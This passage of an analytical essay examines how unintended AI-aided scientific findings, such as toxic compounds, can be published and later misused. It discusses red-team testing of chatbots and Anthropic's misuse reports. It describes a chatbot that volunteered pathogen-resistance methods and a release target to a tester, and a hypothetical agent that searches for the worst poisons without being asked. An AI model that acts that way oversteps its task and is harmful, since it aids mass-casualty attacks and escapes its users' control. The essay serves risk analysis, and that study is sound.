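# Accidental discovery and misuse in AI-accelerated science: where one ends and the other begins

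## The steps from an unintended finding to deliberate harm

AI-accelerated science is research in which AI systems propose, run or interpret a large part of the work, so that a laboratory finds more per year than its staff could find alone. Most of the findings are useful or unremarkable. Some may be dangerous even though nobody was looking for anything dangerous, and someone who later reads about them may use them to cause harm. People who study the risks of AI often divide them into accidents and misuse, and this sequence involves both.

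In a hypothetical case, a chemical company uses an AI system to screen compounds for a new insecticide. The system flags one candidate that would be extremely toxic to people. The team drops it because it would be too dangerous for farmers to use, but publishes the whole data set, including the rejected compounds, so that other chemists don't have to repeat the work. Two years later, a group that wants to kill people finds the entry, makes the compound and uses it as a weapon.

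This story is hard to classify as either an accident or misuse. The company stumbled on something it did not want, but its software worked as intended and nobody was harmed in its laboratory. The group plainly misused a published fact and may never have used an AI system, though it might never have had the idea without the screening run. It helps to consider each step separately.

| Step | In the example | Who acts | What they intend |
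|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The system screens compounds | The chemists, through the AI system | A better insecticide |
| Finding | One compound turns out to be extremely toxic to people | The AI system, on a task the chemists set | Nobody intends this result |
| Recognition of the danger | The team sees the flag and drops the compound | The team, perhaps outside readers later | A safe product |
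| Publication | The data go online | The team and its employer | To share results |
| Acquisition | The group finds the entry and grasps what it could do | The group | Harm |
| Use | The group makes the compound and releases it | The group | Harm |

The discovery-to-misuse route is the sequence in which an accidental discovery (roughly, a finding that neither the researchers nor the people who set the AI's task were looking for) becomes public and someone then deliberately uses it to do harm. The intent to harm first appears after the finding is published and before someone acquires it, and every step from then on is deliberate.

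The order of the steps is less fixed than the table suggests. Chemists routinely rule out compounds because they are toxic, and the team that does so may never consider that someone could make a weapon of one. The finding can lead to deliberate harm just as well if a hostile reader is the first to think of that use.

### What AI changes along the way

The change is easiest to see in the search. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT‑5, a language model, to a laboratory that robots operate. The task was to lower the cost of making a protein without growing living cells. The model designed a batch of reactions, the robots ran them, and the model used the measurements to design the next batch. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the laboratory ran more than 36,000 reactions on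 580 plates and cut the cost of the protein by 40% compared with the best earlier result. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the technical account by Smith, Wong and colleagues, reports that the six rounds that GPT‑5 designed covered 29,527 distinct mixtures over six months. People still chose the objective, wrote the robots' protocols, loaded the reagents and bought the extra ingredients that the model suggested.

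The 36,000 reactions were variations on one recipe for one standard test protein, so they offered fewer chances of a harmful surprise than a screen of 36,000 unrelated compounds would. The number of experiments alone is not enough to judge that risk.

Interpretation has also sped up. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and its partners had about 2,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) analyze existing data from roughly 8 million mouse brain cells in 32 minutes, a result that OpenAI confirmed on October 21. Unexpected findings can come from existing data as easily as from new experiments.

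The findings depend on the direction of the search. OpenAI says that GPT‑5 identified cheap mixtures that people had not tried in that setting. Users want such a system to find untried options, which is also why they cannot say in advance what it will find. *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, recounts a much-cited result: a drug-discovery AI run in reverse can produce 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. Anyone who runs the system in reverse is looking for toxic molecules, so they are not an accidental discovery. The result bears indirectly on the insecticide case, because a model that scores molecules for toxicity in order to avoid it also identifies the most toxic ones.

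Whether a dangerous finding is recognized depends on what the experiment measures and who reads the output. In the protein work, software checked details such as plate layout, controls and reagent volumes in each of GPT‑5's designs, and robots then measured how much protein each mixture produced. There is no reason to think any of the mixtures was dangerous, but a danger that affected none of these quantities would have gone unnoticed. GPT‑5 also recorded surprising results in a laboratory notebook. Smith and colleagues say it wrote so many entries and proposed so many reagents that they asked it to rank its own proposals. The model is therefore taking over part of the reading, which could improve recognition, provided somebody tells it to look for danger.

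Confirming a suspicion is also hard, at least in biology. In a Financial Times report that The Irish Times ran as *Artificial intelligence*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which evaluates the biological risks of AI models, said that a jump in a model's cyber capabilities is easy to detect, but that detecting one in biology would typically take slow and costly laboratory work. He was talking about testing models, but a team that wondered whether one odd result was dangerous would face the same obstacle, and it might reasonably decide against making the thing to find out.

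Humans still decide whether to publish a finding, and in science they usually do. Smith and colleagues published the full recipes for their best mixtures because other laboratories could hardly have checked the result without them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the danger in this habit an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

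Acquisition is probably getting easier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user in China who had Claude, the company's AI model, gather public information on directed-energy weapons and turn it into briefings for senior officials. One of the weapons was a microwave system that had become public only days earlier. An expert used to need a long time to search a large literature for the relevant entry, and a hostile group could give much of that work to a model.

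AI can help people use a finding to cause harm, but its help may not be enough. Another case in Anthropic's account concerns a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and then test-fired one. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the users asked Claude why. This is misuse of AI, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The insecticide group misuses knowledge, because it deliberately uses a finding to cause harm, whether or not it also uses AI.

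### Whether it has happened

A search of news reports on chemistry and biology up to December 2026 found no documented case in which someone did harm using a dangerous finding that an AI system had made unintentionally. This is fairly weak evidence that no such case exists. People who build weapons do not disclose the research they used, and with a delay like the two years in the example, harm from a 2026 finding would not occur until 2028.

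The nearest real case comes from software, though the discovery was not accidental. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, used an AI tool to find a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system (Infosecurity Magazine, *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher*). The flaw, called Copy Fail, had been there since 2017 and lets someone who already has access to a machine take full control of it. According to a UCLA notice (2026), Lee's report reached the Linux security team on March 23, the developers had a repair on April 1, and public disclosure followed on April 29. Within 24 hours of disclosure, a working attack program was freely available, and by April 30 there were reports of real attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on May 1 (Canadian Centre for Cyber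 Security, *Vulnerability Affecting Linux*, 2026).

This case includes the whole second half of the route, and it took about a day rather than the example's two years, partly because a software attack needs no materials. It happened even though the finder had warned the maintainers 37 days before going public. CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* reports that some researchers found Theori's AI-generated disclosure unhelpful, so it may not have helped the defenders much either. But the discovery was deliberate, because Lee was looking for flaws. The harm also looks small so far. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft saw only limited exploitation, most of it by people trying out the published program.

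Direct misuse of AI, by contrast, has a long record. Anthropic's account covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and weapons software. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* counts among them five cases of biological research that could have aided weapons development. In all of these, people already had their purpose when they turned to the AI system, and none of them used a dangerous result that someone else's AI had produced by chance.

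So the route from discovery to misuse is, for now, an inference from how research works, and it is unclear how worried people should be about it. It is only one part of the risk AI poses in biology, and David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that scientists have no consensus yet on how large that overall risk is.

### Sources, drivers and catastrophes

Much of the disagreement over the insecticide case is about what counts as a source of risk. The international standard ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and a risk source as an "element which alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk". Because of the words "or in combination", the toxic entry in the data set qualifies as a risk source, even though it harms nobody until a group makes the compound. The group, the AI system and the open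 database also qualify. ISO's definition therefore allows accidental discovery to be a risk source, but doesn't show that it should be listed as a separate one.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, adopts ISO's definition and faces the same imprecision, conceding that distinguishing a hazard (a potential source of harm) from other risk sources is partly subjective. For biological weapons, he chooses to treat the AI model's capabilities as the hazard. In his pathway, a malicious person uses the model to design, produce and release an agent. The pathway does not include a finding that an innocent laboratory made and published.

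An upstream driver raises the probability of a harm whose immediate cause comes later in the sequence. A dry summer is an upstream driver of damage by arson because more burns when someone sets a fire. The same thing can be both an upstream driver and what ISO calls a risk source, but ISO's definition does not include a position in the sequence.

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told the Financial Times that the information behind a bioweapon is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine. These results need not be accidental, because "dual-use" describes what a result can do, not what the researchers were looking for. A laboratory that studies a poison to treat its victims, for example, does dual-use research on purpose.

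Chin counts a risk as catastrophic when it threatens something like several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Most versions of the insecticide story stay far below that threshold, so the example helps clarify the concepts but is a poor guide to scale. When the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, it killed 13 people and injured thousands. The attack was horrifying, but Chin's threshold is more than a hundred thousand times that death toll. The route from accidental finding to deliberate harm would matter to estimates of catastrophe only if the finding concerned something that spreads by itself, like a pathogen, or something that could bring down systems on which millions of people depend.

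### What hangs on the label

Anyone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe category by category has to decide which category a case like this belongs in. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about the case, including how likely it is. But if one classifies it as an accident because the discovery was unintended, and the other as misuse because the attack was deliberate, their estimates for both categories will differ. A third forecaster who includes it in both categories and then adds them together will count the same catastrophe twice.

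The label also determines whom people expect to prevent the harm. Chin's measures against intentional harm include checks on AI companies' customers, detection of malicious use and better security for the models. For unintentional harm, he lists better accountability and analysis of why AI systems failed. In the insecticide case, a customer check would rightly have approved the chemical company, and monitoring for malicious use would have found chemists looking for an insecticide. There would have been little failure to analyze, because the AI system did what the team had asked. The points at which somebody might have stopped the harm were the decision to publish the full data set and, later, the group's attempt to get what it needed to make the compound.

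Controls at that later point do not depend on where a buyer got the idea. In biology, the heads of the large AI companies have asked the US government to require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. The Hindustan Times reported in the autumn of 2026 that no such law had passed. Even with a law, screening orders for known dangerous sequences works only if someone has already recognised the danger. If only the buyer understands what a published sequence can do, the supplier has nothing to compare the order with and can only check who the customer is.

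## When a discovery counts as accidental

The chemical company in the insecticide case found a compound it was not looking for. Calling this an accident could mean that nobody intended the finding, that nobody foresaw it, or that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. These are different claims, but they are easy to confuse.

"Unforeseeable" is a stronger claim than "unforeseen", which is stronger than "unintended". If no competent person could have foreseen a finding, then presumably nobody did, and people can hardly search for something that has never occurred to them. The weaker claims don't imply the stronger ones. If the chemists knew at the outset that some candidates would be toxic to people, the result was unintended but foreseen. If the thought never crossed their minds but any toxicologist would have raised it, the result was unforeseen but foreseeable. The danger was unforeseeable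 only if the whole field had good reason to think such compounds harmless.

As defined earlier, a discovery is accidental if the people involved did not intend it, whether or not they foresaw it. Outsiders can usually check intent, because teams state their aims in research plans but rarely write down everything they foresaw. The drawback is that the label does not indicate how likely the finding was or whether anyone deserves blame for it.

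### Aimed and unaimed searches

Scholars of science have long studied accidental discovery as serendipity, though almost always the welcome kind. Yaqub (2018), in *Serendipity*, collected 118 examples, starting from the papers of the sociologist Robert K. Merton, and sorted them by whether the researchers had a defined problem in mind and whether the discovery solved that problem or another one.

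| Type | Search | What the finding solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertonian | Aimed | The problem in hand, by an unexpected route | Goodyear wanted rubber that could stand heat and got it when a mixture touched a hot stove |
| Walpolian | Aimed | A different problem | Pfizer tested a drug for angina, which became Viagra |
| Bushian | Unaimed | A problem people already had | Fahlberg, studying sugars in general, noticed a sweet taste on his hands (saccharin) |
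| Stephanian | Unaimed | A problem nobody had yet posed | Benedictus dropped a flask whose pieces stuck together, and later made safety glass |

The scheme also covers dangerous findings if "problem" includes the problems of people who want to do harm. The insecticide compound is then Walpolian, because the search had a target and the finding served someone else's purpose. An AI system told to explore a data set and report anything odd would produce Bushian or Stephanian findings. A dangerous Stephanian finding would be especially hard to catch, because nobody would have thought of the harmful use yet and a reviewer would not know to look for it. If a weapons laboratory got its weapon through a lucky spill, the discovery would be Mertonian, but it would not be accidental in the sense used here, because the laboratory was looking for a weapon.

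Whether a discovery was surprising is a separate question from whether researchers were looking for it. Yaqub holds that a discovery is serendipitous only if it departs from what theory led the observer to expect. He counts the discovery of pulsars because the people who found them did not know that two astronomers had predicted them three decades earlier. This standard would be too generous for dangerous findings, because a team that had not read a published warning should have foreseen the danger even though it did not.

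The distinction between aimed and unaimed searches is also not always clear. A sugar import company had set up Fahlberg's programme of research on sugars, which makes it look less open-ended than it otherwise would. Some scientists also invite surprises. The physicist Max Delbrück spoke of "limited sloppiness", meaning experiments loose enough for something unexpected to turn up. People who ask an AI system for untried options are doing something similar, so they can hardly claim that they did not expect surprises.

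### A surprise that the numbers predict

Salvarsan, an early drug and one of Yaqub's examples, was the 606th preparation in its series. Paul Ehrlich could not have predicted which preparation would work, but he had more reason to expect a success from hundreds of them than from one. Researchers who test hundreds of preparations likewise have more reason to expect an unwelcome result, even if they can't predict which one will produce it.

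Suppose each candidate in a search independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that at least one of *n* candidates is dangerous is then 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ. This is about 1% for 1,000 candidates and passes 50% at roughly 69,000. For 1,000,000 candidates it is 99.995%, and the team should expect about ten dangerous ones.

The larger case is still an accident if the word means only that nobody intended the result. Nobody could have named any of the ten findings in advance, but anyone who did the sum would have known that the programme would produce some. Calling them accidental therefore doesn't excuse the head of the programme, who can arrange for someone to check the output for danger without knowing which entries will turn out to be dangerous.

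A large number of candidates makes a dangerous finding nearly certain only if the candidates are independent. If the million candidates are variations on 1,000 basic structures, and all the versions of a structure are dangerous or harmless together, the chance of finding anything dangerous falls back to about 1%. But if the team did find a dangerous structure, it would have 1,000 dangerous candidates at once, so the average is still ten.

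Whether a discovery counts as accidental also depends on whose search is being counted. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each screen 1,000 different candidates, and each laboratory has a 1% chance of a dangerous finding. No single laboratory has much reason to expect one, but at least one laboratory will almost certainly make one, so the danger is foreseeable for the field as a whole. If all the laboratories rent the same AI system, the company that runs it may be the only party able to see how many candidates are being screened in total.

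### The argument over the word

The AI safety researcher David Krueger objects to the word "accident". *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) is about existential risk ("x-risk") from AI in general rather than about discoveries, but the objection applies here too. In his view, anyone who deploys a technology without accounting for the harm it may do to others should expect something to go wrong. Calling the result an accident makes it sound unpredictable and so relieves the developers of responsibility. "Misuse" doesn't fit either, because almost nobody sets out to destroy the world. He attributes most of the risk to structural causes, such as competition that rewards cutting corners.

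Several people replied that they understood the word "accident" differently. John Wentworth associated it with an obvious risk that nobody had mitigated, which is how he thought industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" suggested that no particular person or organization had done wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but he worried that people would then merely tell developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives that discourage care.

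Steven Byrnes brought up the presidential commission on Three Mile Island, which had "accident" in its name but still assigned plenty of blame in its report. He also wanted to keep some such word because people new to the subject tend to assume that an AI catastrophe needs a villain, and he needed a way to say that the people who switched the system on never wanted the result. Rob Bensinger defended the same distinction and doubted that a harsher term would help. He suggested that a researcher who hears about "recklessness risk" will notice that he doesn't feel reckless at work and conclude that the term applies to somebody else. Bensinger's own complaint about "accident" was that it sounds minor.

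The replies seem right about how people ordinarily use the word "accident", at least in industry and aviation. But Olivier Coutu noted in the same discussion that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word because it suggests that nobody is to blame. Krueger later narrowed his claim, objecting mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two options. Byrnes agreed, and said that neither label fits if two countries send AI systems to war and everyone dies in the crossfire.

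Besides arguing about connotations, Krueger and Byrnes disagree about whether a known side effect counts as an accident. Krueger asked Bensinger whether "intend" meant that the developers sought an outcome or only that it was known or predictable, and he told Byrnes that "a known side-effect is not an accident". The ten dangerous compounds in a search of a million are accidents by Byrnes's standard, because nobody wanted them, but not by Krueger's, because they were predictable. The two could agree on every fact about the search and still disagree about the label, so calling the compounds unintended but foreseeable is more informative.

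### Whose intention counts

AI agents make it harder even to tell what somebody was looking for. Suppose the chemical company hands its whole project to an agent that plans its own steps. To protect farmers, the agent decides to work out what makes compounds poisonous to people and runs a separate search for the most poisonous ones. Nobody asked for that search, though it is a sensible way to pursue a permitted goal.

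The list of poisons is an accidental discovery if people's intentions are what count, but a deliberate one if the agent's own subgoal counts. The definition of accidental discovery uses people's intentions, so nobody needs to settle whether a machine can intend anything. The agent's subgoal still affects the odds, however. The 1 in 100,000 in the calculation above assumes that dangerous candidates turn up by chance, whereas in a search for the worst poisons most of the top results would be dangerous. Anyone estimating the risk therefore needs to know what the agent was searching for as well as what its users wanted.

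The users' wishes may do little to settle whether a discovery was accidental. Krueger suggests thinking of intentions as "incomplete specifications". The company wanted an insecticide and never considered whether the agent might compile a list of poisons along the way, so it neither intended the list nor ruled it out. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* argues that an agent's safety depends on whether it can recognize, resist and report a dangerous path that arises from how it pursues a permissible goal, not merely on whether anyone has asked it to do harm. This standard seems fair, and it treats this kind of surprise as foreseeable. The article also acknowledges that there is no public evidence of an agent starting a biological-weapons project by itself. If one did so against its instructions, calling the result an "accidental discovery" would be misleading,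 even though no human had wanted it, because the problem would be a loss of control.

Another difficulty arises when a reader sees the danger before the finder does. Yaqub retells a story in which William Ramsay showed an audience of about 500 the vivid colours of his newly discovered gases, and only Georges Claude realized that neon could be sold as lighting. Yaqub required his examples only to be plausible, so the story may be embellished. Similarly, Fahlberg had already made saccharin by another method, but he had no reason to taste it then, and Yaqub dates the discovery to when he noticed its sweetness. If a discovery requires someone to recognize what has been found, then a hostile reader who spots the poison in the company's data is its discoverer, and the discovery is deliberate.

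The reader could not have spotted the danger without the entry that the company had produced by accident, so it is clearer to count the recorded result as the finding and to note separately who recognized the danger, and when. A team that missed the danger did not foresee it, but whether it should have depends on what a competent colleague would have noticed in the same data at the time. The attacker's success is weak evidence that a colleague would have noticed, since he was looking for weapons and may have had years to do it. The standard could also rise. Once an AI model can reliably flag hazards in a data set, a laboratory that never ran the check will find it harder to say that nobody could have known.

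### Three cases

In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for insecticides when he made tabun, the first nerve agent. A trace of it made him and an assistant ill. German law required companies to report inventions of possible military value, and the army later had tabun manufactured as a weapon. Germany did not use it in the Second World War, but Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s.

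Tabun counts as an accidental discovery if the test is intention, because Schrader wanted to kill insects. But the danger may have been foreseeable, since he was searching for poisons and chemists in Berlin had reported four years earlier that the vapours of related compounds made people ill. The main surprise was probably how strong the effect was. The later decisions by the German army to develop the compound and by Iraq to use it were deliberate.

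The 40,000 toxic molecules mentioned earlier, from *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* by Fabio Urbina and colleagues (2022), were not an accidental discovery. The researchers, who develop drugs, were preparing a demonstration for a conference on chemical and biological weapons, and they deliberately set their software to favour toxicity instead of penalizing it. The molecules were computer predictions, and the researchers did not make them. They wrote that the possibility of such misuse had never struck them before they were invited to the conference, but it was foreseeable because their software already scored molecules for toxicity. If the same software had flagged a few toxic molecules during ordinary drug research, those would have been accidental discoveries.

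The third case concerns David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and one of a small group of biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies. According to SFist's 2026 summary of a New York Times report, one chatbot told him how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and pointed out a weakness in a large transit system where someone might release it. The chatbot added steps he had not requested. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," Relman said.

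He was looking for dangerous output, and companies hire testers because they expect some, so only the particular ideas were unexpected. The episode would be a better example of an accident if the chatbot had given the same ideas to a student revising for an exam, without being asked for them. It may not have been a discovery, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say that such outputs reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. The account does support the worry about agents, because the system went beyond the question without anyone telling it to.

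### What US policy expects researchers to foresee

For years, US rules on dual-use research relied on the foreseeability test. The US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity introduced the term "dual-use research of concern" in 2008, according to *Balancing Innovation and Safety*. The term covered research that, "based on current understanding, can be reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge that someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*, which quotes the definition, points out that it is hard to apply because scientists cannot easily know how a finding may be misused without insight into the minds of people who would misuse it.

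Policies of 2012 and 2014 made the task more manageable. *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification* explains that they covered work with fifteen named pathogens and toxins if a scientist could reasonably anticipate any of seven experimental outcomes. A 2024 policy covered research that "is reasonably anticipated to result, or does result" in a listed outcome, according to Virginia Tech's staff guidance, *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight*. The words "or does result" brought in results that nobody had anticipated. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that an executive order issued the day before instructed officials to revise or replace it.

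The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), drops the phrase "reasonably anticipated". It bars federal money for work on biological agents if the work "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily, and could have serious consequences for society. "Seeks" covers intended results, "substantial risk" covers foreseeable ones, and "achieves" covers results that nobody intended or foresaw, as soon as they occur. The lead scientist must then stop the work immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognize and report an unanticipated result can lose its grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

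This is a sensible way to treat accidents because it doesn't punish people for being surprised and gives them a strong reason to notice. But the policy leaves "substantial risk" undefined. A milder category, research with the potential to lead to such an outcome, requires independent review before it can receive funding. The policy says research has this potential if relevant experts would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". It excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely, and gives no numbers. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will make the rules less clear.

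The policy would not have applied to the insecticide company. It covers microbes, other infectious material and toxins of biological origin, so it excludes synthetic poisons, and its funding ban applies only to federal money. It also does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new forms of biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the design in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the document alludes to the risks of AI but does not call for a ban on its use in hazardous biological projects. Instead, an interagency group is to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

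Scientists and their institutions also assess each project separately. If the 1,000 laboratories were doing biological research, each with a 1% chance of a dangerous result, every scientist could reasonably report that such a result was highly unlikely, and all the projects could pass through this system. The laboratory that made a dangerous finding would then have a duty to stop and report it, provided that somebody there recognized it.

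## When a later use counts as misuse, and what it does to the earlier cause

The group that made a weapon from the insecticide company's data misused knowledge, perhaps without using an AI system. Most definitions of misuse in AI policy concern what people do with an AI system, so they may exclude this group.

### Misuse of AI and misuse of knowledge

In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say misuse occurs when a user intentionally instructs an AI system to take actions that cause harm, against the intent of the developer. The insecticide group did not instruct an AI system, because it only read what the company had put online. The chemists did instruct one, but they wanted to protect crops. So the sequence can end in mass murder without any misuse in this sense. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their risk areas are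 not exhaustive, so the gap is not an oversight.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, use a looser definition that includes all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Taken alone, this definition would cover the insecticide group, but their subject is attacks that use AI or exploit its weaknesses, and they set indirect threats aside.

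Under the EU's AI Act (2024), misuse doesn't require bad intent. Providers of high-risk AI systems must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that departs from the system's intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A nurse who relies on a diagnostic system for patients it wasn't designed for misuses it in this sense, even if she is trying to help them. The definition doesn't cover the chemists, who used their system as intended, and the Act also exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research.

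| Case | Shah and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group asks a commercial chatbot to help it make a poison | Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse, if foreseeable |
| A state trains its own AI system to design poisons, then uses one | Not misuse, because the developer wants this | Malicious use | Not covered, because the Act exempts military systems |
| A nurse relies on a diagnostic system for the wrong patients | Not misuse | Not malicious use | Misuse, if foreseeable |
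| A group finds a poison in published data and never uses AI | Not misuse | Outside their scope | Not misuse |

All three leave out the last case, so it helps to separate misuse of AI from misuse of knowledge. The two can occur together. If the group asks a chatbot to explain the company's entry, it misuses both the chatbot and the finding.

The distinction affects which safeguards can help. Most of those that Shah and colleagues propose against misuse, such as training models to refuse harmful requests and limiting access to vetted users, keep attackers away from a dangerous capability, but they can't keep anyone away from a fact that is already online. Another of their proposals, using AI to strengthen society's defences, could still help because it aims to prevent severe harm even when attackers have a dangerous capability. Such defences would work just as well against someone who had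 only read about the compound.

### Harm that nobody intends

Intent matters both when someone makes the finding and when someone causes the harm. Either can be deliberate or accidental, in any combination.

| | Someone intends the harm | Nobody intends the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone sought the finding** | Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents as weapons, and attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018 | A Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax in 1979 and killed more than 60 people |
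| **The finding was accidental** | Schrader found tabun while looking for insecticides, and Iraq later used it against Iran | Hypothetical: a laboratory repeats another team's surprising result on a virus to check it, and the altered virus escapes |

The scientists in the hypothetical laboratory know what they are making and make it on purpose, but they are not misusing anything, because scientists are supposed to check each other's surprising results. Their work could still cause harm if what they made escaped, as the SARS virus did from a research institute in Beijing in 2004. Nine people fell ill, and one of them died. That virus came from nature, not from an unexpected experimental result, but a laboratory can lose control of either.

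For some findings, replication could be more dangerous than misuse. As an invented example, suppose 100 laboratories repeat a published experiment and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape. The chance of at least one escape is then about 10%. If a single hostile group has a 5% chance of success, an accident is roughly twice as likely as an attack. The comparison would be very different in chemistry, because a spilled poison doesn't spread from person to person. But anyone who considers only the misuse of accidental discoveries will overlook accidents in the laboratories that repeat them.

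Some people's intentions also make a release hard to classify as either an accident or misuse. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) quotes Sandberg and Nelson's description of a chain that leads to a biological release and begins with an "irresponsible, misguided, or malicious" intention. In 1997, for example, farmers in New Zealand illegally spread a virus that kills rabbits after the authorities had refused to approve it. They meant to harm the rabbits but had no wish to hurt people. If a similar release had infected humans, some would have called it misuse and others a reckless accident.

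### Five scientists and a chatbot

*Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, September 10, 2026) covers the biological cases in Anthropic's account of misuse. Its details show how hard it is to recognize misuse even when the developer can read the conversations.

Anthropic described five cases. In one, researchers asked for help with a grant application for work that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but the work would take place at a military institute. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In a third, someone had Claude draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour; the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The other two cases involved toxins. One researcher built an atlas of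 venom molecules to look for painkillers, though some of the molecules could paralyse people. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep their descriptions vague in progress reports.

All five people or groups were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reports that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate or nefarious. It could establish that the scientists had broken its rules by getting around restrictions to use its models in countries where it does not offer them. It banned both toxin researchers for that reason. If misuse requires an intention to cause harm, as Shah and colleagues define it, none of the five is a confirmed case.

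Several experts thought the disclosure sounded more alarming than it should have. According to the Greek news site Dnews, the virologist Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research told the journal *Science* that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology. Virologists often study mutations that have already appeared in nature to learn how a virus spreads or causes disease, which doesn't mean they are designing a worse one. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity expert at George Mason University, pointed out that scientists in a blocked country have ordinary reasons to want a useful tool, and that armies in many countries pay for research on infectious disease. He would want to see a researcher's publications and funding, the institution's affiliations, and evidence that the country has an active weapons programme before linking the work to weapons.

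Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against risky experiments, strongly disagrees. He argues in *Anthropic Park* that the chikungunya work could produce nothing useful, so the only reason to do it today is to threaten or do harm. This doesn't follow, because the same essay mentions scientists who published similar work on bird flu more than a decade ago, and even people who thought those experiments reckless seldom suggested that the scientists wanted to hurt anyone. His better argument, in *Anthropic Park 2*, is that conscientious researchers do not hide who they are. Concealment does count against a researcher, but it is weak evidence of a weapons programme, because a scientist who only wanted to use a blocked product would also have to conceal something.

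A researcher's intentions may not settle the matter either. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, and according to Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme before he defected, some learned its real purpose only after a promotion. If they had honestly described their aims to a chatbot, the description would have been misleading. Anthropic concludes that a filter cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such highly technical work, and that the safest course is to give verified users access to the most advanced biological capabilities.

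The five cases show that scientists use AI for research that could be dangerous, but they are poor evidence about misuse in the strict sense. They do illustrate how the same work could lead to either deliberate or accidental harm. Anthropic worried that the bird flu research would produce knowledge that someone could deliberately use to cause harm, and that it could lead to a laboratory accident.

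It is also unclear how much the AI contributed. In the bird flu case, Anthropic estimates that the model's help was mostly clerical. Wain-Hobson quotes Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, who said scientists could have managed every example he had seen without AI. But Eloit worried that AI puts such methods within reach of more people, and he called the risk of "discovering entirely new strategies for increasing virulence" very real. The second worry is more relevant to accidental discovery, since someone could find a new strategy without looking for one.

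### Does the attacker's choice cancel the company's part?

Suppose the insecticide group clearly wanted to kill people and did. One might then say that the company's publication no longer matters, because the group, not the company, caused the deaths.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré (1959) defended a principle of this kind in *Causation in the Law*. Applied to the insecticide case, their reasoning runs as follows:

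1. The attack would not have happened if the company had not published the entry.
2. The group acted freely. Nobody forced or tricked it, and it faced no emergency.
3. The group acted deliberately, intending to kill.
4. The group was informed. It knew what the compound would do.
5. The group set out to exploit the situation that the company had created.
6. When someone freely, deliberately and knowingly exploits a situation that another person created, this breaks the causal connection between the other person's conduct and the harm.
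7. Therefore the group caused the deaths, and the company only gave it an opportunity.

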